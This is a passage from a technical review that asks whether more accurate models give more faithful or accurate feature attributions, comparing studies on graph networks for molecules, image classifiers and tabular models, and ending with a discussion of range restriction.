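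CAM gives every atom a separate score for each of the 100 outputs, and the team added up the scores across the width of each peak. The ground truth came from the same quantum calculation, which shows how much each atom contributes to the core and virtual orbitals behind a peak. They labeled the contributing atoms 1 and the others 0, then averaged the attribution AUROC over all peaks.

To test whether better predictions came with better attributions, they sorted the 6,000 test molecules into ten equal groups by prediction error. For GATv2, the average attribution AUROC for virtual orbitals fell from 0.83 in the best-predicted group to about 0.6 in the worst. For core orbitals it fell less, from 0.70 to about 0.6. The Graph Net's attributions also got worse as its errors grew. The GCN's attribution AUROC stayed near 0.5, or chance, in every group, although it too predicted some molecules much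 better than others.

Accuracy varied between inputs to the same network, so the trend could reflect how hard the molecules are. A peak that combines many jumps to widely spread orbitals is probably harder to predict, and its causes are harder to reduce to a list of ones and zeros. Kotobi and colleagues conclude that a network captures the orbitals better when it predicts the spectrum better, but the group averages fit both explanations.

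One of their examples compares two peaks from a single molecule. GATv2 predicted the peak near 288 electronvolts almost exactly, and its attribution AUROC for the virtual orbitals was 0.88. Near 292 electronvolts, the predicted height was off by about 10% and the AUROC was only 0.52. For core orbitals, the AUROC was above 0.9 at both peaks. Differences between molecules can't explain the lower AUROC for virtual orbitals at the second peak, but differences between the peaks could, because peaks at higher energies tend to combine more jumps.

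Of the three networks, GATv2 had the lowest average relative error at 0.031, followed by the Graph Net at 0.042 and the GCN at 0.047. The median attribution AUROC was above 0.7 for the first two, while the GCN averaged about 0.5. The GCN was therefore worst on both measures, but its error was only slightly larger than the Graph Net's. The team suggests that attention and a global state help with spectra, which depend on the whole molecule. In 2020, by contrast, GCNs had the best attributions and Graph Nets were erratic, so the best architecture depends on the task.

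Individual molecules can show a much weaker relation than group averages do. Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, trained models to reproduce the Crippen formula, whose atom weights serve as the correct scores. They measured the agreement between an attribution a and the true weights g as

overlap = (a · g) / (|a| |g|)

which is 1 if the two are proportional and −1 if every score has the right relative size but the wrong sign.

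Their main model was a random forest that reads molecular fingerprints. The attribution method removes every fragment that contains a given atom and records how the prediction changes. Because this removes much more than one atom, they also calculated an adjusted ground truth, which credits each atom with the total weight of the fragments that contain it. The attributions had an average overlap of 0.54 with the original weights and 0.75 with the adjusted ones. If every atom had received the same score, the overlaps would have been 0.32 and 0.61.

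Across 5,000 test molecules, the correlation between the adjusted overlap and the size of the prediction error was only −0.11. Errors did differ at the extremes, averaging 0.55 for molecules with overlaps above 0.8 and 0.82 for those with negative overlaps. But a chemist could infer little about a molecule's heatmap from the accuracy of its prediction. The X-ray results may hide similar scatter, because each of their ten points averages about 600 molecules.

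### More training data

Rasmussen and colleagues also varied accuracy between models, by training the random forest on nine datasets of increasing size. Four of them show the pattern:

| Training molecules | Average prediction error | Average correlation of atom scores with Crippen weights | Test molecules whose scores sum to the wrong sign (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 84 |
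| 500 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 387 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 468 |
| 150,000 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 672 |

The average correlation improved with each increase in accuracy, so these four models would have a perfect PARC of 1. The improvement was modest, however, and most of it came early. The overlap had largely leveled off by 5,000 molecules, while the prediction error kept falling, from 0.73 to 0.58.

The last column moved in the opposite direction. With more data, more heatmaps suggested the wrong sign for a molecule's predicted value. As the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 to 150,000, the error for one molecule fell from 1.91 to 0.58 to 0.01, but its adjusted overlap also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70 to −0.33. The largest forest had learned that a furan ring lowers the prediction when three other fragments are present, although the formula contains no such interaction.

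The team blames the fingerprint for rules like this, because it records whether a fragment is present but not how many times, and unrelated fragments can share an entry. A forest must therefore use combinations of fragments to approximate a simple sum. The strange heatmap may have accurately shown the strange way the forest got the right answer. This curve applies to random forests, because the team trained its graph networks only on the largest dataset.

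Rasmussen and colleagues also offer a reason for the low attribution scores on the 2020 solubility task. They say Sanchez-Lengeling's team trained those networks on measured solubilities rather than on the output of the Crippen formula. The formula's weights match the measurements only imperfectly, so even a network that had learned the chemistry well would not have reproduced those weights.

### Comparing kinds of model

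On the Crippen task, a graph network predicted far better than the random forest but had slightly worse attributions. Its root mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the forest, but its average overlap with the true weights was 0.47, compared with 0.54. The graph network's heatmaps also varied more in quality, with many almost perfect and many badly wrong.

Rasmussen and colleagues traced one common error to the attribution method. In one molecule, the method gave chlorine a negative score, although chlorine raises the true value. When they replaced the chlorine with hydrogen, the network's prediction fell by 0.68, close to the true change of 0.65, so the network had learned chlorine's effect. But when the attribution method deleted the chlorine, the prediction rose by 0.53. The neighboring carbon's features still listed three heavy neighbors and no hydrogens, so the network's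 input contradicted itself.

A second network, trained without those neighbor counts, gave chlorine the right sign. Its prediction error was nearly as low, at 0.168, but its average overlap was 0.45, no better than the first network's. The wrong sign for chlorine therefore accounted for little of the first network's attribution error.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) compares several graph networks on 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks. In three tasks, the networks predict whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen. In the other four, they predict whether it contains an indole (two particular fused rings), a fragment known to cause false positives in drug screening, more than four rings, or a ring of more than six atoms. The paper measures predictive performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct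 with the share of true cases found.

The most accurate network was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the messages from an atom's neighbors instead of averaging them. The table gives the average F1 over the seven tasks and the average attribution AUROC for atoms, on molecules that contain the pattern:

| Network | F1 (%) | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | IG | Gradient times input | GNNExplainer |
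|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 97.7 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GCN | 92.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| GAT | 86.4 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

With the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the order of the three networks by attribution accuracy matches their order by predictive accuracy. With IG and gradient times input, the top two networks switch places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 1/3. GNNExplainer has a tau of −1/3. Three networks are too few to draw firm conclusions, since a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Proszewska and colleagues report a notable correlation between predictive performance and attribution accuracy, especially on the false-alarm fragments, where F1 ranged from 54% to 93% across their networks.

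Their other main finding was that accurate networks still had poor attributions. GIN had an F1 above 98% on five of the seven tasks, yet the AUROC of its IG attributions averaged 0.72, and GNNExplainer did little better than chance. They suspect that message passing spreads information to neighboring atoms, which makes the pattern harder to locate. They also acknowledge that the networks may not have learned the intended chemistry.

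The F1 scores suggest that the large-ring task has that second problem. Three quite different networks all scored 91.63%. Only 5.5% of the molecules contain a large ring, so a network that always predicted "no" would score about 91.8% if the team weighted each class's F1 by its size. GIN reached only 93.0%, so it may have learned very little about ring size. A heatmap that failed to find the large ring could then be faithful to the network.

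For molecules without the pattern, Proszewska and colleagues expect a good attribution to give all atoms similar scores. An attribution fails if any atom is an outlier by a standard rule (its score lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the scores). IG passed only 39% of the time on GIN, and the correlation with predictive performance was much weaker on this test. This requirement is questionable, however. The rule ignores the absolute size of the scores, so an attribution fails if one atom scores 0.01 and the others are near 0.001. A network may also use some atoms as evidence against the pattern, and a correct attribution would then make them stand out.

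The model with the best attributions on measured drug activity was again not a graph network. Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, used data on 350 proteins to examine pairs of compounds that share a core but differ at least tenfold in potency. If the atoms outside the core are responsible for the difference, their average attribution score should be higher in the more potent compound. The "global direction" score is the share of pairs for which this holds, and guessing would get about half right.

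Random forests did best on this test, with a method that swaps each atom for an unfamiliar type and records the change in the prediction. Ordinary graph networks did worse with all five attribution methods tried, although the two kinds of model predicted about equally well. The average root mean squared error was 0.34 for the graph networks and 0.35 for the forests, but the forests' predictions correlated better with the measurements (0.95 against 0.89). The best attribution method also differed between the two kinds of model, so the gap on this test may be due partly to the methods.

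Amara and colleagues then changed how the graph networks learn. Their new training objective adds a penalty:

(difference predicted from the unshared atoms alone − measured difference in potency)²

This pushes the network to attribute the difference between two compounds to the atoms that differ. The average prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but the global direction score improved for 60–66% of the proteins, depending on the attribution method. An alternative penalty, which compared predictions for the whole compounds, reduced the error to 0.31 but did not match this improvement. The least accurate of the graph networks therefore had the best attributions.

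The penalty trains the network on almost the same quantity that the test measures, so some improvement is unsurprising. The result still shows that training can change attribution quality and predictive accuracy in opposite directions. Even with the new penalty, the graph networks did worse than the random forests.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar molecules

Accuracy on ordinary test data may be a poor guide to attribution accuracy. Suppose one network detects the fragment that determines the label and another relies on molecular weight, which happens to predict the label just as well in the training data. If the test molecules come from the same source, both networks may be 95% accurate, although only the first has learned the cause. If weight no longer predicts the label in new molecules, the second network's accuracy falls to chance while the first's stays at 95%. Attribution accuracy would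 then match accuracy on the new molecules much better than accuracy on the original test molecules. McCloskey and colleagues' edits exposed this kind of gap in networks with nearly perfect test scores.

In the X-ray study, Kotobi and colleagues tested the networks on unfamiliar molecules by adding a methyl group to each of 40 molecules, which made many of them larger than any in the training data. The average relative error rose from about 0.03 to 0.18 for the GCN and GATv2, and to 0.13 for the Graph Net. Attribution AUROC fell by 25–35% for virtual orbitals and by 30% to over 40% for core orbitals. The Graph Net lost the least accuracy and had the smallest AUROC drop for virtual orbitals, but GATv2 had the smallest drop for core orbitals.

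Prediction and attribution both got worse, but the GCN's figures are hard to interpret. Its attribution AUROC was near 0.5 on the full test set. If it also started there on these 40 molecules, a drop of 35–40% would put it around 0.3, well below chance. If the network's attributions had only stopped identifying the relevant atoms, its AUROC would have stayed near 0.5, so something else about the larger molecules must have affected the scores.

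Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, approached the question from the other side. They trained networks to rely on the ground-truth atoms and measured whether predictions on unfamiliar graphs improved. Their training objective is

loss = prediction loss + λ Σᵥ aᵥ (Σ꜀ ∇ᵥ log ŷ꜀)²

Here aᵥ is 1 for nodes outside the ground truth and 0 for the others, ŷ꜀ is the predicted probability of class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalizes the network when small changes to irrelevant nodes would affect its output.

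The team used two synthetic datasets, in which the network has to find triangles or pentagons, and two molecular ones. They removed every example from the molecular datasets whose label disagreed with the ground truth. They divided each dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight or number of motifs, trained on one group and tested on the others. The score for a guided network is its relative gain in accuracy over an ordinary network, so a gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.77.

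With GATs, all 32 scores in the main comparison were positive, ranging from 0.01% on one grouping of the mutagenicity data to 10.58% on the triangles. But each score is the largest of the gains on the three other groups. If the guidance had no effect and each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, the largest of three independent gains would still be positive seven times out of eight, or in about 28 of the 32 cases. The consistently positive scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and reporting only the largest gain exaggerates the size of the improvement.

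GATs also benefited more than the other architectures. On molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups, guidance made a GIN less accurate in two of the four weight groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the expert annotations may be incomplete, or that a GIN needs structural information that the penalty suppresses.

The penalty is also an imperfect way to control what a network uses, because it applies only to gradients at the training graphs, which can be zero even for nodes the network uses. However, the team checked that guided networks' predictions mostly stayed the same when only the ground-truth nodes kept their features.

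Zhang and colleagues report these gains only for shifted data, so their results do not show whether guidance also helps on ordinary test molecules. Amara and colleagues' results suggest that it does not always help, since their networks got better attributions but worse predictions on ordinary data. Together, the studies make it plausible that reliance on the right atoms matters more for accuracy on shifted data than on ordinary data. A direct test would measure the same networks' attribution accuracy and their prediction accuracy on both kinds of data.

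Zhang and colleagues also used their procedure to rank attribution methods. They took the fragment that each method highlighted most often, trained a new network to ignore everything else, and measured the gain. On the mutagenicity data, most methods helped, but less than the ground truth did. On the triangles, many methods scored exactly zero. These zeros are uninformative because the most common fragment was a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and there was nothing to penalize.

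Like any comparison with ground truth, this procedure would give a low score to an attribution that correctly revealed a shortcut.

### When the two senses of faithfulness disagree

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* scores the same attributions on how well they match the ground truth and how faithful they are to the network, though it does not vary the network's predictive accuracy. On molecules where the task is to detect a benzene ring, the two scores ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders.

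For both measures, the attribution consists of the 25% of atoms with the highest scores. Accuracy is the Jaccard index, the number of atoms in both the attribution and the ground truth divided by the number in at least one of them. If a method picks five atoms and two of them belong to a six-atom ring, the attribution and the ring together contain nine atoms, so the accuracy is 2/9, or 0.22. When a molecule has several valid rings, the accuracy is that of the best match.

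Unfaithfulness measures how much the prediction changes when only the highlighted atoms keep their features:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p ‖ q))

Here p contains the network's class probabilities for the whole molecule, and q contains those for the masked version. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the network gives benzene a probability of 0.9 before masking and 0.6 after it, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, which gives an unfaithfulness of 0.20. Lower scores are better, and an unchanged prediction scores 0.

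The results for benzene, and for a second task in which positive molecules contain fluoride and carbonyl groups, were as follows:

| Method | Benzene: accuracy | Benzene: unfaithfulness | Fluoride and carbonyl: accuracy | Fluoride and carbonyl: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| Plain gradient | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| PGExplainer | 0.169 | 0.375 | 0.079 | 0.372 |
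| PGMExplainer | 0.154 | 0.433 | 0.078 | 0.426 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.205 | 0.438 | 0.089 | 0.315 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.129 | 0.444 | 0.094 | 0.423 |
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.008 | 0.466 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.291 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Random scores | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.087 | 0.440 |

On benzene, IG was the most faithful method and the least accurate, with less than half the accuracy of random scores. SubgraphX was the most accurate but no more faithful than random scores. Excluding random scores, the more accurate method was less faithful in 23 of the 28 pairs of methods, so Kendall's tau between accuracy and faithfulness is −0.64.

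The conflict does not occur on every task. For fluoride and carbonyl groups, the more accurate method was also more faithful in 24 of the 28 pairs (tau = 0.71), although many of the differences in accuracy were too small to be reliable.

IG's accuracy on benzene was too far below chance to be explained by random variation. One explanation is that the network did not rely on the ring. It was a three-layer GIN, and because message passing has difficulty with rings, it may have used atoms that tend to occur near benzene or in molecules without it. IG's attributions to those atoms would then be correct. SubgraphX's results fit this explanation, because the atoms it selected overlapped most with the ring but preserved the prediction no better than random ones.

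The unfaithfulness measure may also favor IG. It sets the features of all the other atoms to zero, and IG commonly uses zeros as its baseline, so both describe how the network behaves between the real molecule and a blank one. As in other deletion tests, the masked molecules are unfamiliar to the network. It might react strongly to isolated atoms even if it uses the whole ring in a complete molecule.

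IG could also be wrong about the network, as it was on some of the hand-built networks in *WOMBAT*. Replacing the benzene with a similar ring and checking whether the prediction changes would help decide between these explanations.

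## Do more accurate image and tabular models give better attributions?

Photographs, medical scans and tables of business records rarely come with a known rule like those researchers write for synthetic molecules, so researchers compare models on such data using one of two substitutes. Some delete parts of the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution predicts, which tests faithfulness to the model. Others check whether the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the relevant object, which makes sense only if the model uses what is inside the outline.

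### Why ordinary deletion scores cannot compare networks

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) ran nine attribution methods on 12 image networks trained on ImageNet. They computed a deletion score by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels a few at a time and taking the area under the curve of the predicted probability. Lower scores are better, but the score also depends on how confident the network was to begin with. Suppose two networks have identical heatmaps, but one starts at a probability of 0.90 and the other at 0.45. If both probabilities shrink in the same proportion as pixels disappear, the second network's area is half as large, so its attributions appear much better.

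Five of the networks in the experiment had trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Their average confidence was between 0.41 and 0.66, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 for their ordinary versions. The less confident networks did better on deletion with every group of methods. They did worse on insertion, the reverse test, which starts from a blank image and gives better scores when the probability rises quickly. Across networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence.

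### The in-domain single-deletion score

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) designed a deletion test that avoids this problem. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time by filling it with a neutral value, and record how far the network's score for the correct class falls. They then add up the attribution's pixel scores within each patch. The in-domain single-deletion score is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the drops in class score, averaged over all the test images. It is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order in every image, and it averages 0 for random attributions.

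Suppose an image has only four patches, and that deleting them lowers the output by 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 (the last deletion raises it slightly). The attribution gives the same patches 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0. The two lists agree on the first and last patches but swap the middle two, so two of the ranks are off by 1. Spearman's formula gives

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8

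If a second network's outputs were all twice as large, the drops would be 6.0, 2.0, 1.0 and −0.4, but their order and the score would be the same. A network can therefore score higher only if the attribution ranks its patches better, which makes the comparison between networks fair.

"In-domain" refers to the other known weakness of deletion tests, which is that networks may react to a gap in an image simply because they have never seen one. Hesse and colleagues train each network for another 30 epochs on images, half of which lack one random patch. Because the patch is chosen independently of the image, the shape of the gap cannot reveal the class, whereas it can when researchers retrain a network on images without their highest-scoring pixels. They also use the same fine-tuned network to test every attribution method.

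The score describes the fine-tuned network, not the original, but the two seem to be close. Fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points for every network except BagNet-33, which gained 4.2. Fine-tuning ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, changed its predicted probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average. The average difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older design, was 0.133.

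The ranking of methods also changed little when the deleted patches were filled with noise or a blurred image instead of a neutral value, correlating with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96 respectively. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), however, found that the ordinary deletion score ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 quite differently depending on the fill. The results may differ because Hesse's team fine-tuned the network on each kind of fill before testing with it.

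### Attribution quality fell as accuracy rose

The benchmark covers 23 attribution methods, counting variants and two networks whose design supplies an attribution directly. These are some of the scores:

| Method | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in attribution | BagNet-33 | 0.797 |
| Built-in attribution | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 |
| IG, random-noise baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 |
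| IG, zero baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.196 |
| Plain gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet-50 | 0.070 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | ResNet-50 | −0.005 |

IG ranked first among the 19 methods tried on the ordinary ResNet-50 with a noise baseline and fifth with the usual zero baseline, but even the best score was low. Gradient times input did far worse than IG, although the two were almost equal on the two-layer graph networks that Nerini and colleagues tested. This difference may be because deep networks are further from linear.

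BagNet-33 scores high because it classifies small regions of the image separately and adds up the evidence, so the effect of deleting one patch hardly depends on the other patches.

Hesse and colleagues then changed the network while keeping the methods the same. They count a network's attribution quality as higher if most of the methods score higher on it. The table lists the networks by accuracy on intact ImageNet images after fine-tuning. For BagNet-33 and B-cos, they compare the built-in attribution with the best method on ResNet-50.

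| Network | Accuracy (%) | Attribution quality compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 68.4 | Higher |
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | Higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalization or bias terms | 73.3 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalization | 75.1 | Higher |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.8 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | – |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9 | Lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | Lower |
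| ResNet-152 | 78.8 | Lower |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82.7 | Lower |

All six networks that are less accurate than ResNet-50 have better attributions, and all four that are more accurate have worse ones. The team concludes that there is a trade-off between accuracy and attribution quality, though it is smaller for some design choices. For the same gain in accuracy, making the network wider reduces attribution quality less than making it deeper does. Removing batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, improved every method's score but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. For almost every method, attributing the class score instead of the probability calculated from it gave better results without reducing accuracy.

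Accurate networks may score lower partly because the score measures the importance of one patch at a time. This suits networks that treat patches separately, but it misses evidence that appears in several places. The more accurate standard networks seem to depend less on any single patch. Deleting the most damaging patch in each image lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 27 points, ResNet-152's by 21 and the transformer's by 18. When deleting any one patch has only a small effect, it is harder to predict how the patches rank. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BagNet-33 lost only 13 points and had by far the highest score.

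The trade-off concerns faithfulness to the model, so ResNet-152 may still rely more on the right parts of the picture than ResNet-18 does.

### Larger networks and expert outlines

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used outlines as the ground truth. They compared 11 networks, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a transformer with 303 million, on three yes-or-no tasks. Two tasks use chest X-rays on which clinicians had marked COVID-19 infection or pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the third uses photographs of pets. They trained seven networks from scratch and started the other four from pretrained weights. They repeated every run with three random seeds and applied five attribution methods to 200 test images per seed.

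Their main measure, Relevance Rank Accuracy, is the share of the attribution's top-scoring pixels that fall inside the expert's outline, where the number of top pixels equals the number of pixels in the outline. If the outline covers 5,000 pixels and 2,000 of the top 5,000 are inside it, the score is 0.40. Randomly chosen pixels would score roughly the average share of the image that the outlines cover.

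| Task and method | Chance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, IG | 0.181 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| COVID-19, Grad-CAM | 0.181 | 0.258 | 0.253 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
| Pets, IG | 0.297 | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.328 |
| Pets, Grad-CAM | 0.297 | 0.368 | 0.411 | 0.383 | 0.368 | 0.313 | 0.315 |
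| Pneumothorax, IG | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Pneumothorax, Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Most of the scores are only slightly above chance, and network size makes little difference. The clearest gain is on the COVID-19 images, where Grad-CAM scored much higher with DenseNet-201 than with DenseNet-121. On pneumothorax, IG's scores are very low but still about twice the chance level, which is low because the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image.

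Beating chance means little if the object is usually in the middle of the picture. Nourelahi and colleagues mention that a blurry spot in the center, made without a network, correctly locates about 52% of ImageNet objects by a common standard. Some of the margin over chance on the pet photographs could also come from photographers centering their subjects.

Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of whether attribution quality varied with size within a family of networks. They found no significant difference in 48, the largest network did best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. The families were small (four ResNets, three DenseNets or two transformers), so the largest network would come first in about 14 of the 42 significant tests even if size had no effect on the ranking. The result is evidence that size doesn't help much, but only weak evidence that smaller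 networks are better. Most of the differences were negligible or small.

Half of the tests used a second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, which is not very informative here. It averages the share of positive scores inside the outline and the share of negative scores outside it. For an outline that covers 30% of the image, random scores would give 0.3 and 0.7, which average to 0.5. The precision values for IG and plain gradients were all between 0.495 and 0.504. Grad-CAM produces only positive scores, so its chance level is half the outline's share of the image, or about 0.15 for the pet images. Cedro and Chlebus compare it with a baseline of 0, which makes its values of 0.16 to 0.23 look better than they are.

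Model size is also a poor proxy for accuracy. On pneumothorax, the largest transformer had a predictive AUROC of 0.80, while the small ResNet-18 reached 0.86. On the other two tasks, nearly all the networks scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so those results can show little about whether more accurate networks give better attributions.

One exception, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays, gives limited evidence about a wider range of accuracy. It never fully converged on the pet photographs and reached an AUROC of 0.85, while the same architecture trained from scratch reached 0.99. The more accurate version had better Relevance Rank Accuracy with four of the five methods. With IG, it scored 0.357, compared with 0.328 for the less accurate version. But ViT-L/16, with an AUROC of 1.00, also scored 0.328 with IG, so a difference in architecture was enough to offset the gain.

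Nourelahi and colleagues had earlier found a similar result over a wider range. Their 12 networks had accuracies from 40% to 77% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the more accurate networks did not generally localize better. AlexNet, the least accurate design, localized worst, but DenseNet-161, the most accurate on average, was not the best. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points, depending on the design, but improved localization for the three gradient-based methods, including IG, and hardly changed it for Grad-CAM. Adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients, so their heatmaps contain less speckle, which can improve the match with an object's outline whether or not the network relies more on the object.

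Outlines may also miss what a network used, such as the hospital's stamp on an X-ray. Cedro and Chlebus say such shortcuts may be one reason for the poor scores on pneumothorax, but they note that the outlines are also so tiny that small errors lower the scores a lot.

Another check by Cedro and Chlebus supports this caution. They randomized ten layers of a network and measured how much its heatmaps changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the pet photographs, IG's heatmaps changed by 0.71 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and by 0.99 for one pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network's attributions therefore depended more on what it had learned. Yet across all their tests, pretraining worsened the heatmaps' match with the outlines about as often as it improved it.

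### Tabular models

In a table, each column is a feature, so deletion is simpler than it is for images or molecules. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) on 32 datasets. They tested three attribution methods that work with any model:

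- LIME makes slightly altered copies of an example, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the scores.
- Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but it replaces random groups of features with baseline values and weights the results so as to approximate Shapley values.
- Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the prediction.

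The team grouped the models by F1 score, in steps of five points, and averaged five measures of the attributions within each group. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the attribution scores and the changes in the prediction when features are altered. *Selectivity* tracks the prediction as features are removed in order of importance, and lower values are better. *Average* and *maximum sensitivity* measure how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. *Complexity* is the entropy of the attribution scores, which is higher when the credit is spread over more features.

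The following averages are for examples that all three models classified correctly. The paper reverses the sign of faithfulness so that lower is better on every measure. Here, faithfulness has its normal sign, so higher is better.

| F1 score (%) | Faithfulness, LIME | Faithfulness, Kernel SHAP | Faithfulness, Feature Ablation | Selectivity, Kernel SHAP | Average sensitivity, Kernel SHAP | Complexity, Kernel SHAP |
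|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 2.70 |
| 60–65 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.90 |
| 70–75 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 3.61 |
| 80–85 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 2.57 |
| 90–95 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.36 | 3.82 |
| 95–100 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 4.49 |

Kernel SHAP's faithfulness fell by half from the worst models to the best. Across all ten groups, Kendall's tau between the F1 range and faithfulness is −0.82 for Kernel SHAP, 0.20 for LIME and 0.11 for Feature Ablation. Feature Ablation's high scores are expected, because it calculates importance in almost the same way as the test does.

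Selectivity varied little between methods and had no steady trend, but it was best in the top group, where Kernel SHAP's faithfulness was worst. Maximum sensitivity was erratic, reaching 72.6 for Feature Ablation in one group of wrongly classified examples, although average sensitivity there never rose above 0.9.

The groups contain different datasets, however, so the decline in Kernel SHAP's faithfulness may not be related to accuracy. In the complexity column, an entropy of 2.70 corresponds to credit spread evenly over about 15 features, and 4.49 to about 89. Some datasets in the top group must therefore have at least about 89 features. Kernel SHAP used 200 altered copies per example regardless of the number of features, and a linear model with 100 coefficients is much harder to fit from 200 copies than one with ten. The method may have been less precise on the datasets where the models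 happened to be more accurate.

Pereira and colleagues also attribute the variation mainly to the datasets. They found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features, and weaker correlations for the other measures. Comparing the three models within each dataset would separate the effect of accuracy from that of the data's difficulty.

One comparison in the study holds the datasets roughly constant, because the team also explained examples in each group that all three models got wrong. LIME was more faithful on the correctly classified examples than on the misclassified ones in eight of the ten groups, Kernel SHAP in six and Feature Ablation in five. A correct prediction is therefore a slight sign of a more faithful LIME attribution, but almost no indication of how faithful the other two methods are.

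### How the range of accuracy affects the result

Most of these results seem to count against the 2020 proposal. But Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues damaged their networks until some were useless, while most of the image studies compare networks that already work. A relation that is strong over a wide range can vanish or reverse in a narrow part of it, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

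Here is an invented series of eight networks:

| Network | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Attribution accuracy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

From network A to network E, attributions improve with every gain in accuracy. From E to H, they get slightly worse each time. Over the whole series, the more accurate network has the better attributions in 22 of the 28 pairs, so PARC is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57, and the ordinary linear correlation is 0.99. Among the four most accurate networks, PARC and the linear correlation are both −1. A researcher could therefore correctly report that attributions track accuracy across the whole series, or that there is a trade-off between them among the last four networks.

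A narrow range can also hide a relation that never changes direction. Suppose the linear correlation is r over a wide range, and that a second study covers only a fraction u of the original spread in accuracy. If the slope and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the second study is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.9 and the standard deviation of accuracy shrinks from 0.15 to 0.01, then u is 1/15 and r′ is only 0.14. A study would need about 420 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Few studies train that many, though one examined 30,000 small networks.

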